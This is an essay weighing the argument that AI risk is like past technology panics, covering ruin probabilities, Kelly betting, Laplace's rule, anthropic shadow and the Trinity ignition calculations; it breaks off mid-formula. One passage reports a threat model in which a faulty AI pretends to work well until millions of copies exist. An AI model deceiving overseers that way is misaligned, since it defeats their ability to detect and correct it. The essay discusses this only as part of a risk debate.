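# Whether AI differs from earlier technologies that provoked fears of ruin

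## The objection and the argument it attacks

Some researchers and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end civilization, and many of them add that even a small chance of this is reason enough to slow AI down or stop it. Critics often answer that the same reasoning would have stopped electricity, vaccines, recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another) and nuclear power. Philosophers call this kind of objection "proves too much." If an argument's steps lead just as well to a conclusion we know is false, at least one of them must be mistaken. The argument for caution rests on an idea from the mathematics of gambling.

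### Ruin and repeated risk

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. For humanity it would mean extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The textbook example is a gambler who loses his whole stake and so cannot go on playing. Having no money is for him an *absorbing state*, a state that a process can enter but never leave. Losing nine-tenths of the stake does not put him in an absorbing state, since he may win it back. Similarly, a famine or a reactor accident is not ruin, however many people it kills, unless it leads to extinction or permanent collapse.

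Repeating a risk is dangerous when it could lead to an absorbing state, such as ruin. If each act carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n acts is (1 − p)^n. One 1% risk leaves a 99% chance of survival, a hundred leave about 37% (0.99^100), and five hundred leave less than 1%. For any fixed p above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as n grows. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

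That claim goes further than the formula supports, because the formula assumes that p, the risk from each gamble, stays fixed. Suppose the first risk is 1% and each later one is half the one before. The risks then add up to 2%, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 98%. So repetition is a reason to reject a standing policy of accepting such gambles, but a much weaker reason to reject a single gamble or a series that quickly grows safer.

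Taleb and his co-authors distinguish ordinary risk management from the avoidance of ruin. Ordinary risk management suits harm that is local and recoverable, where one accident does not cause the next and past data show how often accidents happen. Such harm has thin tails, meaning that no single event can dominate the total, just as no single person can weigh more than ten average adults. In these cases it makes sense to multiply costs and benefits by their probabilities and compare them. Ruin is a danger when harm spreads through connected systems and has fat tails, meaning that one event can outweigh all the others together, as one rich person can own more than the poorest two billion. In these cases Taleb and his co-authors would eliminate the possibility of ruin instead of weighing it against benefits, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the act.

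Their reason is that permanent harm is infinite, so any probability of it above zero, multiplied by the harm, exceeds every finite benefit. This is the weakest step in the paper. If the harm really is infinite, a chance of one in a trillion counts for as much as a chance of one in two, and even scratching your nose becomes indefensible. They anticipate this example and reply that life has survived trillions of small natural variations over three billion years, so we may treat the probability of ruin from such variations as practically zero. But calling a probability "practically zero" requires a threshold, so the size of the probability matters after all. On their project's web page, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues also deny that the principle is related to Pascal's wager, the argument that a slight chance of infinite reward in heaven justifies religious belief.

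Refusing a technology can also end in ruin, as Alan Forrester argues in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, a 2019 post on his blog Conjectures and Refutations. Following the physicist David Deutsch, he argues that our present knowledge is full of errors, some of which might destroy civilization, and that the only defence is to get better at finding and solving problems. His example is the Black Death, which killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population and was not caused by technology. Europe recovered, so the example falls short of ruin. Still, his general point defeats the version of the argument that treats ruin as an infinite loss. If adopting and refusing a technology both carry some chance of infinite loss, multiplying chance by loss no longer favours either choice, and one has to ask which chance is larger.

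A finite version of the argument survives this. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) states it as a safety rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we may ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we might accept from an AI that threatened the species. He compares the burden of proof to that of a criminal trial, where the prosecution carries more of it because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. His rule governs when to take a danger seriously. Applied to electricity, it implies that somebody should have checked for danger, which is not absurd. The objection therefore works only against arguments that draw a stronger conclusion.

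### The argument written out

With the stronger conclusion in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developing AI carries some chance of ruin, perhaps a small one.
2. Ruin is so great a loss that even a small chance of it outweighs ordinary benefits.
3. People should not do things whose risks outweigh their benefits.
4. Therefore people should not develop AI, at least until somebody has shown that the chance of ruin is absent.

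The same argument would have applied to electricity. Nobody in 1880 had proved that widespread electrification would be safe, so there was some chance of ruin, and by this reasoning nobody should have wired a city. Whoever first tried vaccination could not rule out creating a terrible new disease. A biologist splicing genes in the 1970s, or an engineer starting up a power reactor in the 1950s, had no proof of safety either. Only line 1 mentions the technology, so lines 2 and 3 apply word for word in each case.

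Such examples can show that a premise is false, but not, as critics sometimes say, that the argument's form is invalid, because an argument of this form cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. To show that a premise is false, the critic needs two things. First, line 1 must have been true of electricity in the same sense in which it is supposed to be true of AI. Second, the conclusion about electricity must be false. A good outcome is not enough to show this, since somebody who plays Russian roulette once and lives has still made a bad decision. The critic has to show that going ahead was right given what people knew at the time. This is easy for vaccines, since smallpox was already killing great numbers of people. Even a critic who succeeds completely leaves the question about AI open, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

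People often raise a different objection alongside this one: past alarms were false, so this one is too. That objection generalizes from past cases and doesn't challenge the logic of lines 1 to 4. A person could accept that logic and still doubt line 1 because alarms are usually false. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained in a 2024 post that people kept offering him single cases, most recently old fears about coffee, as though one false alarm settled the matter.

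The four examples also differ in how dangerous they could have been, and only recombinant DNA had a stated mechanism of its own that could plausibly have led to ruin. Electricity kills by shock and fire, which cannot spread from one city to end life on another continent. For vaccination, Alexander imagines a freak super-pathogen, and in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), also on Astral Codex Ten, he gives it a 0.000000001% chance, an invented figure meaning "almost never". Opponents of nuclear power feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of weapons. The first two have limits, and the third leads to ruin only through nuclear war. Physicists of the 1940s did consider whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight, which would be a clear mechanism for ruin, but they were worried about bombs, not power stations. With recombinant DNA, biologists themselves asked whether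 an engineered microbe might escape from the laboratory, multiply and spread disease. Because microbes reproduce, such an accident could grow far beyond the place where it started.

### Who presses the objection, and who answers it

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, gave the best-known version of the argument from past alarms in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay on the site of his firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to automobiles, radio and the Internet, has set off a moral panic. He also offered a psychological explanation for such alarms, tracing the fear that AI will kill us back to the myth of Prometheus, but he conceded that a panic does not show there is nothing to worry about. A manifesto he published later that year goes further. It lists electric lighting and vaccines among the inventions that solved material problems,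 and it names "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle" as enemies, as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported. Matthew Yglesias replied, in Slow Boring's *The techno optimists fallacy*, that five of the six inventions on the list routinely save lives, while the sixth, the Internet, had let him waste an hour on YouTube. The benefits of some inventions on a list do not show that the others are good.

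The economist Tyler Cowen came closer to the logical objection in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on his blog Marginal Revolution. In the version that The Free Press ran as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he substituted fire for AI and imagined somebody protesting that everything will burn and that fire can kill people, "All of them!" The protest sounds absurd because we are glad of fire. Cowen also argued that nobody can foresee where a radical technology leads and that extinction is only one distant possibility among many. Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to be calm. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile alien starship on its way to Earth, we would have no idea what came next, but we would not conclude that it was harmless. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction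 at 33%.

The most damaging example, in which caution itself caused the harm, comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Alexander quotes at length in the Astral Codex Ten post on betting. Aaronson wrote that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world, but that by making reactors slow and expensive to build, they forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and brought on the climate crisis. Alexander agrees about nuclear power. He reads Aaronson as arguing against people who would ban AI because it might spread misinformation, and sees no real disagreement between them about doomsday.

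The objection is stronger against some arguments than others. In a *Time* article quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, declared that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions is that everyone dies. He expressly rejected the phrase "some remote chance". No informed person ever believed the same of electricity. Yudkowsky may be wrong, but showing that takes facts about AI. The objection is stronger against Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues from our uncertainty about the future to the precautionary principle, and every new technology has brought plenty of uncertainty.

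The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this use of small or vague probabilities. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, he argues that the claim of a significant near-term threat from AI is implausible at the outset and that its defenders have not offered enough evidence to change that. This seems to me the right objection to focus on, because answering it requires a reason to believe line 1 that was missing in 1880.

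### Three possible replies

Defenders of caution can accept the conclusion for the earlier technologies and say that going ahead without proof of safety was reckless and that we were lucky. Taleb and colleagues take this line on genetically modified crops, though not on small amounts of nuclear energy. It is less absurd than it sounds for recombinant DNA, because biologists held back certain experiments in 1974 and resumed them under rules, which is roughly what line 4 requires. It is very hard to defend for electricity or vaccines, and harder still when the "technology" is a piece of knowledge. Michael Nielsen, who works at the Astera Institute, asks in *ASI existential risk* (2025) whether we should have avoided quantum mechanics, which helped to produce nuclear weapons but also semiconductors and much of modern medicine. He observes that some may say yes, but that this is far from a universal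 view.

Defenders can instead deny that the argument covers the past cases, either because line 1 was false of them or because the chance was too small for line 2 to hold. Taleb and his co-authors say this of vaccination, which they think lacks systemic risk. When the stakes are finite, the size of the chance matters. Alexander's invented chance for vaccines is one in a hundred billion. Multiplied by the eight billion people alive, that is less than a tenth of one expected death, far fewer than any useful vaccine prevents. A 1% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths. The difference matters less to anyone who also counts the people who would never be born, since with a large enough future even the smaller chance means many expected lives lost. This is one reason the argument keeps returning to its infinite version.

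Alexander makes the same denial more neatly with a betting example. Imagine a daily coin flip, double or nothing, which you call correctly 75% of the time. You start with $1,000. Betting everything each day gives the highest average, about $7,600 after five flips, but by then you have a 76% chance of being broke. After fifty flips, your chance of having anything left is under one in a million. The Kelly rule, which gamblers and investors use to size their bets, maximizes the long-run growth rate instead of the average. If you bet a fraction f of your money, the growth rate per flip is 0.75 log(1 + f) + 0.25 log(1 − f), which is highest at f = ½ and falls without limit as f approaches 1. So you should bet half your money each time and never all of it, even though the odds favor you. On this view, nuclear power, leaded gasoline and thalidomide were partial bets, and society could survive losing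 some of them. AI would be a bet of everything, and if we made ten such bets at even odds, our chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 1,024.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued the reverse, that refusing a technology is the total bet, because refusal is absolute while pursuit comes in degrees and leaves room for safety research along the way. The point about degrees is fair, but unlike extinction, refusal can be reversed a year later. Refusal becomes a total bet only if something destroys us in the meantime that the technology would have prevented. This is Forrester's worry again, and judging it requires comparing probabilities.

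The Kelly argument needs a reason to think that AI puts the whole stake at risk. The remaining reply supplies one by restricting the argument to technologies with some *distinguishing feature*, a property said to make AI a possible cause of ruin where earlier technologies were not. Line 1 then reads "AI has feature F, and F brings a real chance of ruin", which no longer fits electricity. Alexander's candidate for F is that other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways, while a faulty AI might pretend to work well and wait until there were millions of copies.

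### Tests for a distinguishing feature

Such a feature has to pass four tests. AI must have it, and the earlier technologies must have lacked it. It must bear on ruin, not just harm. AI may well spread falsehoods faster than radio did, for example, but falsehoods can do great damage and still leave a civilization able to recover. Finally, someone must have been able to identify the feature before knowing which technologies would turn out well.

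Nielsen's essay shows how demanding the tests are. He assumes machines that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task, and says he does not mean the systems in use when he wrote. His feature is therefore *posited*, meaning that people attribute it to future systems but no existing system has shown it. He fears that such machines would uncover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology capable of ending humanity. Quantum mechanics also led to terrible weapons, so producing dangerous knowledge does not set AI apart. Nielsen knows this, and rests his case on speed. So far people have mostly allowed innovation and repaired the damage as it appeared, as they did with the ozone hole, and he grants that this has worked for thousands of inventions. But it works only while problems arrive more slowly than institutions can respond, and he thinks superhuman machines would break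 that condition. A difference of degree can matter in this way. Whether it brings ruin depends on whether a recipe exists, and Nielsen says we do not yet know of one.

The requirement of foresight responds to a suspicion that Alexander raises against himself, that perhaps the opponents of every technology have had some story about why theirs was the special case. Suppose we compare AI with four earlier technologies on a list of yes-or-no properties, and a coin toss decides whether each technology has each property. The chance that AI has a given property and the other four lack it is one in 32. With twenty properties on the list, there is a 47% chance that at least one is unique to AI, and with a hundred, 96%. Real properties are not coin tosses, but anyone who looks long enough will still find something that only AI has, so uniqueness alone is weak evidence that AI is a special case. The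 evidence is stronger if there is a mechanism that leads from the feature to ruin, and stronger still if somebody described the feature before there was an AI for it to fit. Taleb and his co-authors published their criteria, that harm should spread through connected systems and be irreversible, in 2014 with crops in mind, which gives the criteria some weight here. But an opponent of modified crops might have chosen them to fit crops, which would raise the same suspicion about the case against crops.

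Critics also select their cases, as when a list that runs from electric lighting to vaccines leaves out leaded gasoline. Anyone who classifies AI as an invention has already chosen a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the new one. Alexander proposes a different class, the early human species that gave rise to more intelligent successors. He says the successors wiped them out every time.

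## What a record of failed alarms can prove

The argument from past alarms starts with a list of feared technologies, which usually includes electricity and vaccination. What the list can prove depends on what people feared about them.

### Fears of harm and fears of ruin

In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks grabbed a live wire above a Manhattan street and died in front of a lunchtime crowd. The next month Thomas Edison warned in the *North American Review* that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops, and he said he wanted to prohibit alternating current. Edison had a commercial motive because he sold direct current, but shocks and fires did kill people, and it took insulation, fuses and wiring codes to make electricity safer. The dispute was over how many people the current would kill, and human extinction was never at issue.

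Vaccination drew wilder fears. Edward Jenner published his method of preventing smallpox with matter from cowpox sores in 1798, and within a few years the London physician Benjamin Moseley was warning that a cattle disease might have unknown effects on the human body and mind. In 1802 the caricaturist James Gillray drew patients with small cows growing out of them. Later opponents had better grounds, because doctors often took vaccine from one child's arm to vaccinate the next, which could spread syphilis. Dozens of children caught it that way at Rivalta, Italy, in 1861. Doctors largely removed this danger by growing the vaccine on calves.

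Some of the standard "false alarms" were partly true, even the one about coffee. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in 1675 because he thought people spread sedition in them. Alexander admits in a footnote to his 2024 post about the coffee argument that such rulers had a point, since coffee-house organizing contributed to both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. In these partly true cases, the feared harm came, and people lived with it or reduced it.

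Fears of ruin from things people make are much harder to find before 1945. Samuel Butler, in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, predicted that machines would evolve until they ruled people as people rule horses and dogs, and he called for war to the death against them. Butler was a satirist, and he was describing servitude more than extinction. According to a colleague, the physicist Ernest Rutherford joked in 1903 that a suitable detonator might start a wave of atomic disintegration and make the world vanish in smoke. Francis Aston raised a similar possibility in earnest in his 1922 Nobel lecture, saying that an experiment releasing the energy of hydrogen might set off all the hydrogen on Earth. Stanley Baldwin told the British Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air attack. A longer search would add novels and some more names,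 but probably not dozens of separate dangers.

The list has grown since 1945 and now includes nuclear war and engineered microbes. It is still far shorter than the list of all the new things that have frightened people, and the difference matters when we count failed alarms.

### Counting alarms

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from a run of earlier trials. Suppose that every alarm has the same unknown chance p of ending in ruin, and that before looking at any cases we treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that n alarms pass without ruin is (1 − p)^n, so as n grows, the small values of p gain weight. The average of p under these weights is

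∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is a case of the *rule of succession*. After five alarms and no disaster, the chance for the next is 1/7, or 14%. After fifty, it is 1/52, or about 2%.

Most entries on the longer list, which a critic of caution will naturally prefer, never involved a risk of ruin. New York would have survived its wiring however badly the work had gone, so its survival doesn't show how often ruin follows when ruin is possible. If only fears of ruin count, the figure for 1945 is closer to 14% than to 2%, which is too high to be reassuring.

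The critic can reply that we should count new technologies, feared or not, instead of alarms. In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines someone citing a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one will. Alexander's rival class is the early human species that lost out to more intelligent successors. He counts about a dozen, and twelve extinctions in twelve trials give 13/14, or 93%, by the same rule. But many of the inventions could not have killed anyone on a large scale. An ancestral species can also disappear by slowly turning into its descendant, without being killed off, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA. Writers on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk took shape, call this exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander concludes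 that choosing a base rate takes as much argument as any other way of judging the question.

The result also depends on the starting assumption. With n = 0, Laplace's formula gives the first technology anyone ever worried about an even chance of ending the world, which few people would accept for something like coffee. If we instead start with a low estimate, as though we had already seen 998 harmless cases, the formula becomes 1/(n + 1000), which is about 0.1% whether n is 5 or 50. The record then barely changes the prior, meaning the estimate a person held before seeing the evidence.

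Even the favourable figure of 2% implies a large risk over many alarms. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance of surviving m further alarms after n harmless ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so a world that has survived fifty has only about a 50% chance of surviving another fifty. Huw Price's crude limit for a danger to the species was one in ten million, and we would need a record of about ten million harmless alarms to get below that by counting. Somebody who puts the chance of ruin at one in a billion must therefore be relying on something else, most likely a view of how the technology works.

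### Coffee and the printing press

In his coffee post, Alexander tries to find a version of the argument that makes sense. It might be meant to show that this alarm could be false, since at least one earlier alarm was. That refutes only people who are absolutely certain of disaster, and there are few of them. It might instead be meant to remind the listener of many past moral panics. But people have also worried too little about some things, and he lists tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin among them. To use the reminder as evidence, one would have to show that needless panic is more common than needless calm, and he doubts that anyone has done so.

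Alexander's most useful point is that the weight of an example depends on how it was found. If someone tells you that Russia has good tanks, that is slight evidence that Russia will win its war, as long as the speaker came across the fact by chance. If the speaker was looking for facts in Russia's favour, you learn almost nothing, because a search through a hundred aspects of war would always turn up one. In the same way, you learn almost nothing from a false alarm that someone picked because it was false. Alexander applies this to his own side as well. He had liked the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story that Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of how to make one, but he concedes that this is also a single chosen case.

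A more careful argument uses the record as evidence about the people who raise alarms. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) cites the number of widely expected technological apocalypses, and similarities in how the ideas spread, as grounds for suspecting a common pattern. If people predict doom whether or not it is near, a prediction by itself should neither worry nor reassure us. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is a poor guide to whether there is a fire, but its false alarms don't make a fire less likely. The article accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction needs separate evaluation, so the pattern weakens the authority of the person giving the warning but is not evidence against the mechanism he describes.

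Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, go further and look for traits that separate accurate doomsday predictions from inaccurate ones. This is better than just counting failed predictions, because it allows some past cases to weigh more than others. One trait they stress is that legitimate concerns come with actionable solutions. That seems a poor guide to danger, because a threat can be real even when no one knows how to stop it, as with an untreatable disease.

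In the essay that The Free Press reprinted, Cowen argues from technologies whose effects nobody foresaw, such as fire and printing, rather than from a count of false alarms. He says the press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He also warns that destroying is easier than creating, so a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which many things fit together, and that people become gloomier the longer they speculate. An article in Advisor Perspectives (2023) similarly concludes that slowing down either the printing press or electricity would have been a mistake, although it puts the chance of extinction from AI above zero.

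Cowen's warning about gloomy stories is a good reason to distrust a vivid scenario, but the wider claim that nobody can foresee anything about AI is harder to defend. A commenter on LessWrong's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* observed that a technology's near effects can be knowable even when its distant effects are not. Engineers can say that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to the twenty-second century. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI Risk* adds that Cowen had also called recent progress in AI impossible to predict, yet some people did predict it, and they are among those now worried about controlling AI. Forecasting progress is a different skill from forecasting catastrophe, so this does not show that they are right about the danger, but it does count against the wider claim.

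Alexander objects to the arithmetic that might lie behind Cowen's phrase "distant possibility". If extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, its chance is not necessarily 1%, because the futures are not equally likely and one can make the list as long as one likes by adding detail. He suggests that a person with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and that any other number needs a specific case. This is Laplace's answer for n = 0, but it too depends on how the possibilities are divided, since "everyone dies", "some die" and "nobody dies" cannot each have a 50% chance. A lack of information therefore does not justify either a low or a high estimate.

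Cowen's best defence would be that we might know that most technologies turn out well without being able to foresee what any one of them will do, just as an insurer knows how many houses will burn but not which ones. But the insurer has records of thousands of similar houses, including some that burned. The record of past technologies is much smaller, its cases are less alike, and none of them ended in ruin.

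### Alarms that people acted on

A warning can turn out to be false because people acted on it. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and when the date came, little went wrong. Many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, but many of the engineers thought the repairs had removed it.

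Many small businesses did nothing to prepare for the Y2K bug, and Italy started late and spent little, yet they had few serious problems. This suggests that some of the money spent on preparations was wasted. But it does not show what would have happened if nobody had acted, because many of those who did nothing ran standard software that the manufacturer had already corrected. A small shop can also fix its accounts by hand in January in a way that a bank cannot.

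The evidence is better for the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit the gases. Afterwards the amount of chlorine stopped rising and slowly fell, as the chemistry predicted. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the treaty and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. Scientists have tested the mechanism and can measure the decline in chlorine. Nobody can rerun the 1990s without the computer repairs, and we have no similar measurements to use instead.

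An alarm that led to action should not be counted as false unless there is evidence that inaction would have been safe. It should not automatically be counted as true either, because then anyone whose prediction failed could claim to have prevented the disaster. The biologists' pause over recombinant DNA raises the same difficulty. Removing such cases shortens the record of false alarms, and those that remain are often the ones in which nobody thought the danger serious enough to do much about it.

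### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

No list of past alarms, however long, can include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write the list. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that past alarms are weak evidence about new kinds of catastrophe, because we necessarily live in a world where the earlier alarms failed. Its author later added that the argument might be "too clever".

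The worry is a form of *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be counted. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were bad for people. A second researcher, who picked ten young people on the diet and saw all ten reach a hundred, would learn a great deal. The dispute is over which researcher humanity resembles when it looks at its own past.

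Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that our position is like that of the first. They were writing about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose dangers scientists estimate from the frequency of past events. Suppose that a disaster has probability P in some period, and that observers survive it with probability Q. Among those still alive at the end, the share who have a disaster in their past is

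PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

Suppose a disaster strikes a planet with probability P = 0.5 and leaves survivors with probability Q = 0.1. Of a thousand inhabited planets, 500 have the disaster, and somebody survives on fifty of those. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and only fifty of these, or 9%, have a disaster in their records. People who took this frequency for the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the disaster gets deadlier, and if Q is zero, people find no disasters in their records, whatever P is. In that case, Ćirković and his co-authors say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the histories that nobody could be around to observe. Q is zero for extinction by definition, so if they are right, the list of failed alarms proves nothing about the risk of it.

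Thomas accepts the formula but denies that it supports the conclusion. The formula predicts what survivors will find in their records when P is known, whereas we have a record and must estimate P. Life's long survival suggests that disasters are rare. But once we take that survival for granted, the disasters in the record suggest a true rate higher than the observed one. Thomas argues that Ćirković and his co-authors count only the second effect, and that the two cancel when we count both. If the record shows k disasters and the chance of surviving each is Q, the chance of surviving all of them is Q^k, whatever P is. Once we know the number of disasters, the fact that we survived them therefore adds no information about P.

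Crisford (2022) had made the same point in *Against Anthropic Shadow* by imagining a planet where a disaster kills nobody but may turn the sky permanently green. Inhabitants who see a blue sky have no reason to raise their estimate of how often disasters happen. One commenter objected that those inhabitants could have seen a green sky, while we could not have seen our own extinction, but later withdrew the objection. Thomas answers it by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and would have seen an extinction, but has seen none. She can clearly treat a long quiet history as good news. Her contemporary on Earth knows the same facts about the Earth's past and should therefore draw the same conclusion about its dangers.

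I am most convinced by an argument that Crisford puts as a bet. You play Russian roulette with a gun picked at random from two, one that fires 999 times in a thousand and one that fires once in a thousand. You survive the first round. If survival were no evidence about which gun you hold, you would not mind switching guns for the second. But keeping the same gun gives you about a one in two chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives you about one in a thousand. Anyone who has to act on an estimate of the risk should therefore treat survival as evidence.

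Crisford found that the shadow returns if there are many inhabited planets and each of us reasons as a random sample from only those observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. He thinks this choice is arbitrary, and it is hard to say what "the same stage" would mean for aliens. A commenter on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Rose's forum post about Thomas's paper, worked through a simple case in which the yearly risk is either 50% or zero, with even odds at the start. After one safe year, the two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence both lower the chance of the dangerous case to one third, just as they would if the danger could not kill the observer. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches the same general conclusion about both rules. *A Pin and a Balloon* still defends the shadow and warns that a natural catastrophe may be so long overdue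 that a small human action could set it off, though it estimates that the Earth probably still has millions of habitable years left.

If Thomas is right, as I think he is, our survival is evidence about the dangers we have already faced, but not about technologies that do not yet exist. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the odds of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. We can infer far less about dangerous technology this way. If the chance of ruin had been 1% every year since 1945, we would still have had about a 44% chance of surviving to 2026.

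The shadow also cannot hide evidence from small disasters, which leave survivors, or from near misses such as the false alarms of the nuclear age, which leave everyone alive. Astronomers can count small craters and estimate from them how often larger asteroids strike. The discussion around *Anthropically Blind*, another criticism of the shadow, covers a possible gap in the record at about the size of disaster that would end the world. One response is to infer that disasters of that size are rarer than the smaller ones would suggest. A believer in the shadow would say that the gap exists because such disasters leave no observers, but would still have to accept the evidence from the smaller ones. This evidence is useful only if the small and large disasters have the same cause and differ mainly in size. A chain reaction that either dies out at once or burns the whole atmosphere has no small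 version, so finding out whether it can happen requires working out the physics.

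## Dangers that known physics can rule out

Physicists have at least once calculated whether a danger that would have killed everyone was possible. During the Second World War, some of the atomic bomb's designers asked whether its heat could start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. The fear had a definite mechanism, and the people who raised it knew more about nuclear reactions than almost anyone else. They answered the question by comparing how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it.

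### From Berkeley to the first test

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb. He hoped the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could make nuclei of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) fuse. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the science writer John Horgan in 1991 that Teller came into the office one day and asked what the same heat would do to the air (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy, and if that energy heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction might burn the whole atmosphere.

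Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there, about the risk. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's account. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives July 1943, probably by mistake. Compton later said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But the two men also feared a German bomb, and according to Nautilus they decided to continue the project while calculating the risk.

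Bethe had already started calculating whether nitrogen in the air could fuse. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so two of them fuse only if they collide very fast or, rarely, tunnel through the barrier between them. He found that fusion of nitrogen in air was "incredibly unlikely", and Teller soon agreed. In further work during the war, scientists at Los Alamos assumed a temperature at least a hundred times higher than any bomb was expected to reach, and still found that the air would lose energy sixty times faster than it gained it.

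On 16 July 1945 physicists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind that morning, because he was worrying that a part he had helped design might fail and spoil the explosion. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the air had caught fire, because the flash lasted longer than he expected. Teller wrote to Fermi that October that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because their conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger.

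### Three in a million

The novelist Pearl Buck made the episode famous in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" (Yiu, 2020, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the government the same thing in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975).

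Buck may have misunderstood Compton, as Bethe believed. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Even if Compton did give her the figure, it cannot have come directly from the physics. The calculation compares the energy gained with the energy lost and gives a ratio. If the losses are larger, it implies that the reaction will die out, without any remaining chance that it will spread. To get a probability, somebody has to judge how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

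Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported. When he later wrote that it was "impossible", he could draw on thirty years of further measurements and tests.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the fullest account of the physics in a secret report they completed in August 1946. That was a year after the Trinity test, so the report cannot have reassured anyone there, although Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war.

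They started with the energy gained. In air with N nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, each nucleus contributes energy at the rate

½ N⟨σv⟩Q,

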